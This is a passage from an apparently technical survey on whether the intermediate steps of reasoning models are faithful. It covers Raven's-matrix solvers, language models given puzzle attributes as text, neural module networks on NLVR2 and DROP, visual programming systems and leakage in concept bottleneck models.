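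The flaw may also explain why LEN and WReN score about 4 per cent on RAVEN's Left-Right, far below guessing. Suppose a network tends to pick large, dark objects when the layout is unfamiliar. In RAVEN, at least one of the seven wrong candidates is usually larger or darker than the right answer, so the network would rarely be correct. In I-RAVEN, the right answer is the largest and darkest combination about as often as it is any other, so the same network would score about one in eight.

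CoPINet has a side branch that takes the eight visible panels and outputs a probability distribution over a fixed number of "rules" for each attribute. Nothing in training connects any of these rules to a name such as "progression", so a reader can't tell what the branch has inferred. Removing the branch lowers accuracy only from 91.42 to 90.04 per cent.

End-to-end networks have advantages, though. CoPINet learns from the panels and which candidate is right, whereas PrAE needs hand-written rules and labels for them. End-to-end networks can also do very well on puzzles without RAVEN's flaw. In *Towards Learning to Reason*, Hersche, Camposampiero and colleagues list an end-to-end network called SCL at 99.9 per cent on I-RAVEN's Center layout and PrAE at an average of 83.8 per cent. SCL is therefore a better choice than PrAE for someone who only needs answers to such puzzles.

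### WReN's added output

An end-to-end network can be given an output that names the rules. Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) did this in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* with WReN, which they trained on PGM, their own set of 1.2 million matrices. One to four triples define each puzzle, and each triple consists of a relation, an object and an attribute, such as (progression, shape, colour).

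WReN scores one candidate at a time. It places the candidate in the gap, turns each of the nine panels into a vector with a label for its position, and computes

score = f(Σ g(y, z)),

where g is a small network that compares two panels, the sum runs over all pairs, and f is a second small network. WReN chose correctly in 62.6 per cent of puzzles, against 42.0 for ResNet-50, a standard image network. Barrett and colleagues also trained a ResNet on the candidates alone, and it scored 22.4 per cent. The same check on RAVEN would measure directly how much its candidates give away.

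The added output consists of twelve probabilities, one for each object (shape, line), attribute (colour, number, position, size, type) and relation (progression, XOR, OR, AND, consistent union) that may occur in the puzzle. The training loss is

L = L_answer + β L_names,

where L_answer penalises wrong choices and L_names penalises errors in the twelve probabilities. With β = 10, accuracy rose from 62.6 to 76.9 per cent. It also rose, from 41.9 to 56.3 per cent, on puzzles that combined familiar triples in new pairs. It did not improve when sizes or colours lay outside the range seen in training (17.2 per cent before, 15.5 after).

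Barrett and colleagues then compared WReN's answers with its added output:

| Part of the output | Answers correct when it was right | Answers correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve entries | 87.4 | 34.8 |
| Objects | 78.2 | 62.2 |
| Attributes | 79.5 | 49.0 |
| Relations | 86.8 | 32.1 |

"Measuring Abstract Reasoning in Neural Networks" concludes that predicting the relation correctly matters most for solving the puzzle. But the twelve probabilities are an added readout, and WReN doesn't compute its scores from them.

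The correlation could arise simply because some puzzles are harder than others. WReN without the added output solved 80.1 per cent of puzzles about the number of shapes but only 26.4 per cent of those about their size. Suppose that 80 per cent of puzzles are easy, and that WReN answers 90 per cent of these correctly and names everything correctly in 96 per cent of them. On the hard puzzles, it answers 25 per cent correctly and names everything correctly in 15 per cent. Suppose also that, within each group, getting the answer right is independent of getting the names right. WReN would then answer 88 per cent of puzzles correctly when the names were right and 35 per cent when they were wrong, almost exactly as in the table.

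The improvement in accuracy is better evidence that the names matter, but only that they matter during training. Learning to predict the names changed the features that WReN also uses to score candidates. Only intervening on those features could show whether a particular answer depends on "progression".

Even a perfect output leaves the reasoning ambiguous, because it doesn't record which labels belong together. For example, a puzzle with (progression, shape, colour) and (XOR, line, type) has the same twelve labels as one with (progression, line, colour) and (XOR, shape, type).

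Removing parts of an end-to-end network can be just as hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues removed WReN's position labels, and its accuracy on PGM fell from 77.94 to 49.10 per cent. They took this as evidence that WReN had been using positions as a shortcut. But without the labels, WReN also has no information about which panels share a row, which is necessary even for solving the matrices without a shortcut.

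### Language models that receive the attributes as text

Experimenters can skip perception by giving a language model the attributes directly. Hersche and colleagues wrote 500 of I-RAVEN's Center puzzles as numbers and asked GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B to predict the missing value of each attribute. A program then chose the candidate that matched the most predicted values. GPT-4 solved 93.2 per cent of the puzzles, and Llama-3 solved 85.0 per cent.

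Hersche and colleagues could measure accuracy for each rule because the models predicted values before an answer panel was chosen. GPT-4 predicted every value correctly under "constant" and "progression", and 99.5 per cent under "distribute three", but only 73.6 per cent under "arithmetic".

In one puzzle, the rows were 8, 2, 6; 1, 0, 1; and 8, 7, with the last value missing. The third value is the first minus the second, so the answer is 1, but GPT-4 answered 6. It may have treated 8, 7, 6 as a progression. Hersche and colleagues found that 32 of 68 GPT-4 errors fit a rule that a model might infer from only part of the matrix. This evidence is indirect, since GPT-4 could also have copied the 6 from the end of the first row.

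Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025) introduced *I-RAVEN-X*, a harder dataset with ten panels in each row and up to 1,000 possible values. They used it to test two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, which generate a long text before they answer. In the table, "arithmetic" is the percentage of values that were correct where an arithmetic rule applied.

| Model | I-RAVEN: puzzles | I-RAVEN: arithmetic | I-RAVEN-X: puzzles | I-RAVEN-X: arithmetic |
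|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 85.0 | 45.0 | 74.2 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4 | 93.2 | 73.6 | 76.6 | 8.4 |
| o3-mini | 86.6 | 74.4 | 81.0 | 60.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.6 | 74.8 | 82.8 | 65.8 |

Camposampiero and colleagues conclude that reasoning models such as o3-mini and R1 are much better at arithmetic than GPT-4 and Llama-3. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because GPT-4 and Llama-3 had to produce a value, while the reasoning models chose one of eight panels, half of which have the right value for any given attribute. If the reasoning models' arithmetic scores come from the panels they chose, guessing would give them 50 per cent.

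The puzzle scores support this interpretation. Arithmetic applies to size and to colour a quarter of the time each, and never to shape. If a model chooses the right value in a fraction q of the arithmetic cases and makes no other errors, it solves ((3 + q)/4)² of the puzzles. For o3-mini, q = 0.608 gives 81.4 per cent, and the model scored 81.0. For R1, the formula gives 83.6 per cent, and the model scored 82.8.

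The formula also shows that a model could solve three quarters of these puzzles without doing any arithmetic. When GPT-4 gets one value wrong and the other two right, two candidates usually match its prediction equally well, and a random choice between them is right half the time. With q = 0.5, the formula gives 76.6 per cent, which is GPT-4's score on I-RAVEN-X.

The evaluation switched to multiple choice because, in early tests, the reasoning models sometimes found relations that held in the matrix but weren't among the puzzle's rules, such as patterns in the binary form of the numbers. A score based on the intended answer counts such a solution as an error. PrAE can't make this kind of "error" because it applies only the rules it was given.

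### When the attribute values are uncertain

A language model given exact numbers also avoids the uncertainty present in the output of PrAE's image network. *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025) simulated this uncertainty in two ways. It added ten random attributes unrelated to the answer, and it replaced each value with a probability distribution. For example, 917 might become a distribution with probability 0.21 on 916, 0.53 on 917 and 0.26 on 918.

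| Input | o3-mini | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact values | 81.0 | 82.8 |
| Ten irrelevant attributes added | 69.8 | 77.0 |
| Uncertain values | 75.6 | 63.0 |
| Both | 17.0 | 23.2 |

The true value always had more than half the probability, so a model could have recovered the exact puzzle by taking the most probable value each time. In its best run, ARLC, a descendant of PrAE that calculates with whole distributions, still reached 88.0 per cent in the hardest condition.

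Camposampiero and colleagues acknowledge that the length of the prompts may partly explain the collapse. Some of o3-mini's wrong answers may also have been unfinished. The model had a limit of 25,000 reasoning tokens (pieces of text) and used 18,482 on average, and the scoring program recorded panel 0 whenever it found no answer. At a higher effort setting, o3-mini used 53,596 tokens on average and still solved only 31.0 per cent. R1 used about 7,000, so the limit is less likely to explain its result.

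*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on a different set of matrices, made up of 200 text puzzles built from character strings and 140 images from RAVEN. The models generally did better on text, even though the images came with RAVEN's flawed answer candidates. GPT-5 solved 54.0 per cent of the text puzzles when choosing a candidate and 60.5 per cent when writing the answer itself, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 56.0 per cent when choosing to 38.5 per cent when writing.

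Haznitrama and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning. When the models had to write the answer, they sometimes found the right rules for the attributes but then produced a string that broke the puzzle's logic. A correct rule in the text therefore doesn't guarantee that the answer follows from it.

### Models that draw the missing panel

A model that draws its answer needs no candidate answers, so it can't exploit them. In *Video Models Start to Solve Chess, Maze, Sudoku, Mental Rotation*, Deng (2025) gave six video models a picture of an incomplete matrix and an instruction, then compared the last frame of each generated video with the solution. OpenAI's Sora 2 solved 73 per cent of the matrices, and the average across the models was 42.2 per cent. Each model was tested on only 15 matrices, so Sora 2's true rate could plausibly be between about 48 and 89 per cent.

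Results for other models and puzzles are less favourable. In *Thinking in Pictures*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models draw the answers to 326 matrices, and a language model graded the drawings against a written rubric. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview scored 57.63 out of 100, and two versions of the video model Wan2.2 scored 16.80 and 17.85. These are average grades, so they can't be compared directly with Deng's success rates.

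PrAE's drawings come from a table of predicted attributes, so a circle that is too big can be traced to a wrong size in the table. If Sora 2 draws a circle too big, it may have misread the sizes in the matrix, inferred the wrong rule, or worked out the right size and drawn it badly. Deng reports that Sora 2 handled progressions of shape and number well but struggled with rotations and combinations of rules. Deng also says there is not yet a principled way to interpret these failures.

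Automatic scoring can miss such errors. For visual analogies, *V-ReasonBench* (2025) accepts a drawing if its mean squared pixel difference from the solution is below 0.1. If black is 0 and white is 1, a drawing with 5 per cent of its pixels wrongly black instead of white has a difference of 0.05 and passes. In a sparse panel, drawing an object at the wrong size could produce a difference that small.

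Having a model draw its answer through a tool could make the attributes visible again. *An Analysis of Architectural Impact on LLM-based Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2025) tests language models on 1,200 matrices without candidate answers, and the models have to call a drawing function to produce the missing panel. If such a function takes shapes, sizes and colours as inputs, a researcher can read those values before the panel is drawn and compare them with the true ones.

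## Question-answering networks made of named modules

The task in every Raven's matrix is to find the missing panel, so PrAE can run the same calculation each time. Questions about ordinary pictures vary, so a system that answers them in readable steps must also choose the steps for each question. *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced such a system for visual question answering (VQA), called NS-VQA. It converts the picture into a table of objects and the question into a short program, then runs the program on the table.

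They tested it on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders that differ in size, colour and material. CLEVR's questions follow 90 logical templates. For "What colour is the cube behind the large sphere?", the program would be:

1. List all the objects in the scene.
2. Keep the large ones.
3. Keep the spheres, and check that there is exactly one.
4. List the objects behind it.
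5. Keep the cubes, and check that there is exactly one.
6. Return its colour.

One image network outlines each object and predicts its colour, material, size and shape, and a second estimates its position in space. A third network translates the question into a program. Each step of the program is a hand-written Python function.

The functions never receive the picture, so all visual information reaches them through the table. If NS-VQA answers "red" and the cube is brown, the error is in a step of the program or a row of the table, and one can find it by checking the program against the question and the table against the picture. Some programs fail, for instance when a step that needs one object receives a list. NS-VQA then raises an error flag and picks an answer at random, so the trace also shows which right answers were guesses.

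Making the intermediate steps readable required labelled training data. Yi and colleagues trained the image networks on 4,000 generated pictures with every object outlined and described. They trained the translator first on 270 questions, three per template, paired with their correct programs, and then on ordinary question-answer pairs, rewarding it whenever its program gave the right answer. NS-VQA answered 99.8 per cent of CLEVR questions correctly, compared with 92.6 per cent for people. With 90 example programs instead of 270, its accuracy fell to 74.4 per cent.

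Rewarding a correct answer can also reward a wrong program that happens to produce it, so Yi and colleagues checked the programs too. With 500 examples, the translator recovered the correct program for 88 per cent of questions. IEP, an earlier system that runs its programs with learned networks instead of Python, recovered about half even with 9,000 examples. In the cases they show, IEP reached right answers through long, wrong programs.

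A harder version of CLEVR shows how useful the separation is. In its training pictures, cubes are only grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders only red, green, purple or cyan. The test pictures swap the two sets of colours. NS-VQA's accuracy fell from 99.8 to 63.9 per cent, and Yi and colleagues traced the fall to the image network, which had learned to recognise shape by colour. They confirmed this by replacing only that network with one whose shape recogniser received grey-scale pictures, which raised accuracy on the swapped colours to 98.4 per cent. FiLM, an end-to-end network, lost less accuracy than the original NS-VQA, falling from 98.3 to 78.8 per cent, but it has no separate shape recogniser to replace.

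### Learning the concepts from answers

Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, trained a system called NS-CL without labels for attributes or programs. NS-CL learns what "red" and "cube" mean from questions and answers, but it still uses an object detector that they trained on 4,000 pictures with boxes drawn around the objects.

NS-CL describes each object with a vector and represents each concept, such as "cube", with another. A learned operator for each attribute maps the object's vector into a space where the two can be compared:

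P(object is a cube) = σ((cos(ShapeOf(object), v_cube) − γ) / τ).

Here cos measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction, γ and τ are constants, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. A step such as "keep the cubes" therefore returns a probability for every object instead of a yes or no, which makes it possible to calculate from a wrong answer how to adjust the vectors during training. Mao and colleagues began training with short questions about pictures of at most three objects, and added relations and longer questions later.

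NS-CL answered 98.9 per cent of questions correctly after training on 5,000 pictures, less than a tenth of CLEVR's training set. It also classified about 99 per cent of objects correctly on each attribute and recovered the right program more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

NS-CL's architecture would allow it to swap the meanings of "cube" and "sphere", but the questions in CLEVR probably prevent this. Some of them, such as "What shape is the red object?", have the label as their answer, so a model that had swapped the two words would get them wrong. NS-CL was less accurate on spatial relations than on attributes, which fits this explanation because no CLEVR question directly asks for the relation between two objects.

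MAC, an end-to-end network, also reached 98.9 per cent on CLEVR, though it used all the training pictures. MAC has no separate description of each object to compare with the truth, so Mao and colleagues tested how well such networks had learned each concept by asking them questions like "How many red objects are there?" NS-CL answered 98.7 per cent of these correctly and IEP 90.6 per cent.

Other systems that learn through a fixed program have produced much worse tables. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) compares one of them, Scallop, with an untrained alternative in which Google's Gemini model fills in the table. On the CLEVR questions that Scallop answered correctly and the Gemini version did not, Scallop had the true attributes only 14 per cent of the time. In one case it labelled a large blue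 sphere "small" but still answered correctly, because the program never used the sphere's size. Lucky answers should be common among questions selected this way, so the 14 per cent figure is weak evidence about Scallop's tables in general. It does show that Scallop's advantage on those questions rarely came from identifying the objects' attributes more accurately.

### "All the dogs are black"

Photographs contain far more kinds of objects and attributes than CLEVR images, so a complete table is harder to fill in advance. A neural module network keeps the program, but many of the program's steps are small networks, called modules, that learn their functions during training. The program determines which modules run and in what order. Training usually scores only the final answer, not each module's output.

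Subramanian and colleagues tested whether modules do what their names say. Their pictures came from NLVR2, a dataset in which a model receives a sentence and two photographs and has to decide whether the sentence is true. For "All the dogs are black", the program is

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs]))).

An object detector first proposes 36 boxes per image. The find module gives each box a probability of containing a dog, and filter multiplies this by a score for "black". The count module converts the probabilities into a distribution over numbers, and equal computes

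P(equal) = Σ P(first count = k) × P(second count = k).

Suppose there are two dogs and one is black. The network assigns the number of dogs a probability of 0.9 for two and 0.1 for one, and the number of black dogs a probability of 0.1 for two and 0.9 for one. The probability that the two counts are equal is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the network rejects the sentence.

Subramanian and colleagues attribute the missed dog in the first section's example to `find` selecting only black dogs, which was `filter`'s job. But if `find` returned only the black dog, both counts should have been one and `equal` should have returned true. The network rejected the sentence, so at least one later module must also have computed something other than what its name describes.

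To measure this, experts drew the correct boxes for each step of 536 examples. The networks received the correct programs, so any errors came from the modules. A module selects a box if it gives it a probability above 0.5. A selected box is correct if its overlap with an annotated box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. Precision is the share of selected boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of annotated boxes that the module found. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high.

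| Version | Answers correct (%) | Faithfulness F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, end to end | 71.7 | no modules |
| Modules with Layer-count | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| Modules with Sum-count | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| Modules with Graph-count | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| Graph-count, words without context | 67.3 | 0.33 |
| Graph-count, pretrained modules | 69.6 | 0.36 |
| Graph-count, both remedies | 68.7 | 0.47 |

The LXMERT network supplies the modules with descriptions of words and boxes. The best possible F1 is 0.89, because the detector proposes no suitable box for some annotated objects.

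Layer-count has the least faithful explanations in the table, but anyone choosing by accuracy would pick it, because it almost matches LXMERT and also appears to explain its answers. The size of the gap between Layer-count and the most faithful version depends on the averaging method. The table averages scores over examples, but when Subramanian and colleagues averaged over every use of a module, Layer-count scored 0.39 and the most faithful version 0.55. Layer-count scored lower than that version under all their scoring methods, but 0.11 should not be read as the proportion of steps that work.

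Like any comparison with annotations, the scores also leave open whether the later modules use find's output.

### How one module absorbs another's work

The three counters differ in what they receive. Layer-count multiplies each box's visual features by the probability from the previous module, sums the results and passes the total through more learned layers. LXMERT computed those features from both the picture and the whole sentence, so they may already encode which dogs are black. Layer-count can then learn to count from the features, so training does little to correct the find module. This resembles leakage in a bottleneck model. In one example, find gave most boxes meaningless probabilities, but Layer-count still returned the correct count of three.

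Sum-count only adds up the probabilities it receives. It has no learned parameters, so if the total is wrong, training adjusts find or filter instead. But it doesn't account for overlapping boxes. If three boxes surround the same dog and each has a probability of 0.9, the count is 2.7 instead of 1. Small probabilities also add up, so twenty boxes with a probability of 0.05 each give a count of 1 even when there is no dog.

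Graph-count learns to merge overlapping boxes and ignore improbable ones. It has fewer than 300 parameters and no access to the visual features, so it can't recognise dogs by itself. It recovered 1.2 points of the accuracy that Sum-count lost, with the same F1 score.

A better counter doesn't solve the problem of context, which is that LXMERT's vector for a word also carries information from the rest of the sentence. In the phrase "red car", the vector for "car" may include "red", so find[car] can learn to find only red cars, making filter[red] redundant. In one NLVR2 example, find[llamas] selected no llamas, presumably because the sentence was about llamas eating and none of the llamas in the picture were eating.

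Removing all the other words before computing the vector fixed this, and the find module then selected the llamas. Across the dataset, the change raised recall from 0.39 to 0.51 but lowered precision from 0.37 to 0.29, so the modules found more of the right boxes but also picked more wrong ones. Accuracy fell by 2.3 points.

The other remedy was to train the find and filter modules on their own tasks first. Subramanian and colleagues used questions such as "Are there any red cars?" from another dataset, GQA, whose pictures have labelled boxes. This improved F1 without lowering accuracy. *Multimodal Representations for Teacher-Guided Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2023) points out, for a similar method, that such labels don't exist for every module.

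Even the most faithful version is reliable only for some objects. Its find module averaged 0.71 for dogs, which are common in NLVR2, but 0.29 for barbells and 0.05 for safety pins. Its relocate module, which often has to locate small parts such as tongues, scored 0.21, lower than Layer-count's 0.27.

Researchers can sometimes see what a module does without annotating boxes. The review *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (2021) describes a module network for outlining objects, in which every module has the same output format. Its developers could therefore attach the last module, which draws the outline, to any earlier one and get a picture of that step. One module turned out to be preparing the image for the others instead of doing what its name describes.

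### Field goals and the missing find step

The same collapse happens in text. DROP is a dataset of questions about passages, many of which describe American football games. "Who kicked the longest field goal?" becomes a program that finds the field goals, picks the one with the largest number and extracts the kicker. Here find spreads its probability over the words of the passage, and Subramanian and colleagues scored it by

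error = −Σ log(probability on the words of span i),

where the sum runs over all the spans that the module should have found. If a passage mentions three field goals and find gives each a third of its probability, the error is 3.3, the lowest possible for three spans. If find puts 0.98 on the longest and 0.01 on each of the others, the error is 9.2.

They measured this on 215 annotated questions. A network trained on answers and some example programs had an error of 11.2 and an answer F1 of 65.3 out of 100. On DROP, answer F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. Simple rules then supplied the numbers and dates that two of the modules should return. With these extra labels, the error fell to 6.5 and the answer F1 was 65.7. The find module's error fell from 13.7 to 7.6, although it received no labels of its own.

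Removing a module can also leave another to do its work. Without the modules for sorting and comparing, the find module has to pick out the longest touchdown by itself. Subramanian and colleagues report that this worsened the error to 8.4, apparently from 6.5. Adding a module that reads the answer directly from the passage has a similar effect. In networks trained without example programs, it raised answer F1 from 60.8 to 63.5 but also raised the error from 6.9 to 9.5.

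On DROP, more faithful modules also generalised better. Subramanian and colleagues trained networks on questions with "maximum" and "greater than", then tested them on questions with "minimum" and "less than". The extra labels raised answer F1 from 32.3 to 78.3. This would make sense if, without them, the find module had learned to return only the longest field goal, which doesn't help when the question asks for the shortest.

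There was no such benefit on NLVR2, where the least faithful network tended to generalise best in three tests with longer programs or new combinations of modules. One possible reason is that these tests changed the number and combination of modules but not what each module does. A counter that can work from the visual features may also depend less on the program. NLVR2 is a weak test of what faithful modules could do, because even the "faithful" network was still far below the ceiling for faithfulness.

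Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021) found a way to correct the find module on DROP without labelling its output (*Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models*). They started with a network that scored 82.1 on questions about the longest or shortest event but only 36.2 on questions that count events. Both kinds of question begin with find, so the difference suggested that the network was choosing the longest or shortest event inside that module.

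They paired each question with a new one, such as "What were the field goals?", and penalised the network whenever `find` gave different outputs for the two. This didn't require an answer to the new question. But a consistent output may still be wrong. When they used pairs only for "longest" and counting questions, `find` could satisfy the requirement by always returning the longest field goal, and the error only fell from 110.4 to 99.2. Adding pairs for "shortest" questions ruled out that solution. The error then fell to 25.9, and the counting score rose to 58.8.

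With all their kinds of pairs and a broader set of questions, the error fell from 46.3 to 13.0, and answer F1 rose from 70.3 to 73.5, slightly above the 72.8 of an end-to-end network called MTMSN. (These errors come from different questions and modules, so they can't be compared with the 6.5 above.)

### Programs that call vision models

In newer systems, a language model writes a program that calls existing vision models, so modules don't have to be trained for each task. The program might call a model to locate objects or answer a simple question about part of the picture. *Visual Programming* (2022) introduced one such system, VisProg. Because VisProg records the output of each step, its developers could inspect about 100 samples per task and sort the errors by source. On GQA, the most common source was a wrong program, which affected 16 per cent of samples.

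*Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) repeated this kind of check on 100 examples from each of three datasets and found that few programs were wrong and most errors now came from the vision models. For the question "Is there either a laptop or a chair that is made of plastic?", VisProg correctly found and cropped the objects. The vision model then gave "no" a probability of 0.69 for the laptop, when the right answer was "yes", and the final answer was also wrong.

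Checking only wrong answers misses programs that are right by luck. In *Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming*, Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) looked at 100 programs written by CodeLlama-7B, a fairly small language model, that had given right answers on GQA. They judged 33 per cent of the programs incorrect, and 23 per cent would have needed substantial rewriting. A stronger language model might write better programs, but answer accuracy wouldn't show whether it had.

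One remedy is to test a program on other pictures. A program that only checks for a dog will correctly answer "Is there a dog to the left of the sofa?" if the dog happens to be on the left. To expose the fault, a language model can describe new scenes along with the correct answers, such as a dog to the right of a sofa with the answer "no", and an image generator draws them. The faulty program fails on that picture. Choosing the program that passed the most tests led to 40 per cent fewer programs that were right for the wrong reasons.

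One can also separate the two sources of error by replacing a stage's output with the correct one, as Zhang and colleagues did with ALANS. *Visual Set Program Synthesizer* (2026) reports this test for a system called CASTER on 20,000 questions. CASTER answered 93.8 per cent correctly with its own object detections and 95.1 per cent with the true ones. Detection errors therefore lowered its accuracy by 1.3 points, and the remaining 4.9 points of error come from the programs. The paper at one point calls perception the bottleneck, which is inconsistent with these figures. The 1.3 is a net figure, so it leaves out any detection errors that cancelled out an error in the program.

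Improving one stage at a time gives similar information. In *No Labels, No Problem*, Marsili and Gkioxari (2025) first trained the language model that writes the programs and then the object detector. On questions about three-dimensional scenes, training the language model raised accuracy from 37.5 to 43.9 per cent, and training the detector added only 0.1 points. On a counting benchmark, training the language model lowered accuracy from 68.6 to 67.6 per cent, and training the detector then raised it to 75.9. Before training, the detector made mistakes that no program could have corrected, such as labelling baseball caps "helmets".

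They had no labels for the programs or the detections, so they used other AI models to judge both. This works only if the judge is accurate enough. On 100 programs that they also graded by hand, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash matched their grades on 87 per cent, and the open model Qwen3-8B on only 15 per cent.

Counts are a particularly unreliable intermediate output. *GeoScope* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well eight open vision-language models count objects in aerial photographs. All eight undercounted when there were many objects, and most began to undercount at about five. In one picture with 33 vehicles, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 10. A program that adds or compares such counts will give wrong answers even if its own steps are correct.

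Because the error is systematic, GeoScope can compensate for it by splitting a view into parts whenever the model counts more than five objects, then adding up the results. This gave 30 for the picture with 33 vehicles. Splitting every view would cause overcounting, because the model reports an average of one or two objects in empty parts. On one benchmark, splitting accounted for 15.6 points of a 16.8-point improvement in the counting score.

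In these systems the program produces the answer. Some newer models instead write the answer themselves, and can zoom in on parts of the picture first. The model still has the whole picture and can answer without using the crop, so the crop may not show the evidence behind the answer. In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested two such models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, on questions about small objects in large pictures. For the questions each model answered correctly, they had GPT-4o check whether any crop contained the object in question. At least one crop did in 57 per cent of cases for DeepEyes and 43 per cent for Pixel-Reasoner.

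This test is lenient because a model passes with one crop that contains one relevant object, even if it then ignores the crop. Hou and colleagues attribute the failures to training that rewards correct answers and tool use, but not relevant tool output. They trained their own model, CodeV, with an additional reward for crops that contain useful evidence, and it produced relevant crops much more often without becoming less accurate.

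## Concept bottleneck models and extra information in concept scores

DeepEyes's crops and the module outputs preceding Layer-count were both weak evidence because the part of the model that produced the answer could also use the image. A concept bottleneck model prevents this by giving its answer stage f only the scores predicted by its concept stage g. But a score named "red wing" can still contain information other than whether a red wing is present.

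### Grading knees and identifying birds

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. The first was to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3. The concepts were ten features that radiologists use to assign the grade, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The second was to identify which of 200 bird species appeared in each of 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes as concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape.

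They trained the two stages in three ways:

- **Independent:** g learns to predict the concepts, and f separately learns to predict the answer from the true concept values. Only in use does f receive g's predictions.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions.
- **Joint:** both learn together by minimising L_answer + λ L_concepts, so a small λ gives priority to the answer.

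In the table, the knee error is the root of the average squared difference between the predicted and true grades.

| Model | Knee error | Species wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| End to end | 0.441 | 17.5 |

On knee X-rays, the bottleneck models did at least as well as the end-to-end network, and the sequential model matched it with only a quarter of the training data. On bird images, the end-to-end network was more accurate, though the joint model came close.

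The bottlenecks got about 3 per cent of the bird attributes wrong. Linear probes on the end-to-end network got 9 per cent wrong, so training a model to predict the concepts made the concepts easier to read from it. Koh and colleagues also trained an end-to-end network with an attached readout for the concepts. It misidentified 16.2 per cent of the birds, fewer than any bottleneck, but editing its readout could not change its answers.

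### Correcting concepts by hand

If a radiologist using a bottleneck model sees that it has mistaken a flaw in the image for a bone spur, she can overwrite that score and let f recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted values with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model had the lowest error, presumably because its answer stage was trained on true values.

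For the birds, Koh and colleagues corrected related attributes together, since a person who looks at the wing can judge every wing-colour attribute at once. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after several such corrections. The data made this improvement easier to achieve than it would be in practice, because the researchers had replaced each bird's annotations with the most common ones for its species. A correction therefore supplied what is typical of the right species, even if the bird in the photograph looked different.

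Corrections did not help every model. When Koh and colleagues lowered λ from 1 to 0.01 on the knee task, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. They concluded that this model's concept scores had deviated from the true concepts.

### When 0.6 and 0.7 mean different species

Suppose two equally common species, A and B, both have red wings. The concept stage gives "red wing" a score of 0.6 for every bird of species A and 0.7 for every bird of species B. Both scores round to "yes", but f can learn to answer A when the score is below 0.65 and B when it is above. f is then always right, although knowing that a bird has red wings doesn't help tell these species apart.

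Now a person correctly confirms that the wing is red by setting the score to 1. This erases the difference that f relied on, so the answer becomes B for every bird and accuracy falls from 100 to 50 per cent.

Scores can differ like this because a classifier's score depends on how far an input lies from its dividing line as well as on which side it falls. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed this with four clusters of points, two on each side of the line between "concept true" and "concept false". On each side, one cluster was about twice as far from the line as the other, and the two clusters belonged to different classes. Knowing only whether the concept was true gave no information about the class. A classifier that received the concept scores still predicted the right class 85.6 per cent of the time. When the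 scores were rounded to 0 or 1, its accuracy was 49.5 per cent, no better than guessing.

### Concepts that should not have helped

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed the same effect with handwritten digits. The task was to decide whether a digit is odd or even, and the only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were false for every image. Half of the remaining digits were odd, so a model that used the concepts as intended would be right half the time, but theirs was right 69 per cent of the time.

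Mahinpei and colleagues trained this model sequentially, so its concept stage never received any signal about odd and even, and the scores carried that information by accident. For example, a 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, and would then get a higher score for "is a 4". They found that this score correlated strongly (−0.72) with the direction along which the images varied most. That direction alone predicted odd or even with 86 per cent accuracy.

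Joint training further encourages leakage, especially when a concept is missing. In another test, each example had three independent hidden numbers, and the task was to decide whether at least two were positive. The bottleneck had only two concepts, "first number positive" and "second number positive". These settle the answer when they agree, but otherwise it depends on the third number, so the true concepts alone allow at most 75 per cent accuracy. The joint model exceeded 90 per cent because its two concept scores also carried information about the third number.

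Mahinpei and colleagues gave the model an extra, unnamed score, hoping it would come to represent the missing concept, the third number. It did so inconsistently across training runs, and the named scores still carried information about the other concepts.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for leakage in the knee X-rays by training models with one concept each. Predicting the grade from the concept's true value gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The independent models had similar errors, but the joint models' errors were between 0.44 and 0.50. With the tenth concept, the joint model's error was 0.44, compared with 0.80 from the true value. An error of 0.44 is about the same as that of Koh and colleagues' end-to-end network, so a single concept score contained nearly all the information the network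 could extract about the grade.

### Scores that depend on the wrong part of the picture

Margeloiu and colleagues also examined which pixels influenced each concept score. They used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels where a small change would most affect a network's output. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. This happened in both the independent and joint models, on images where both had predicted the concept correctly.

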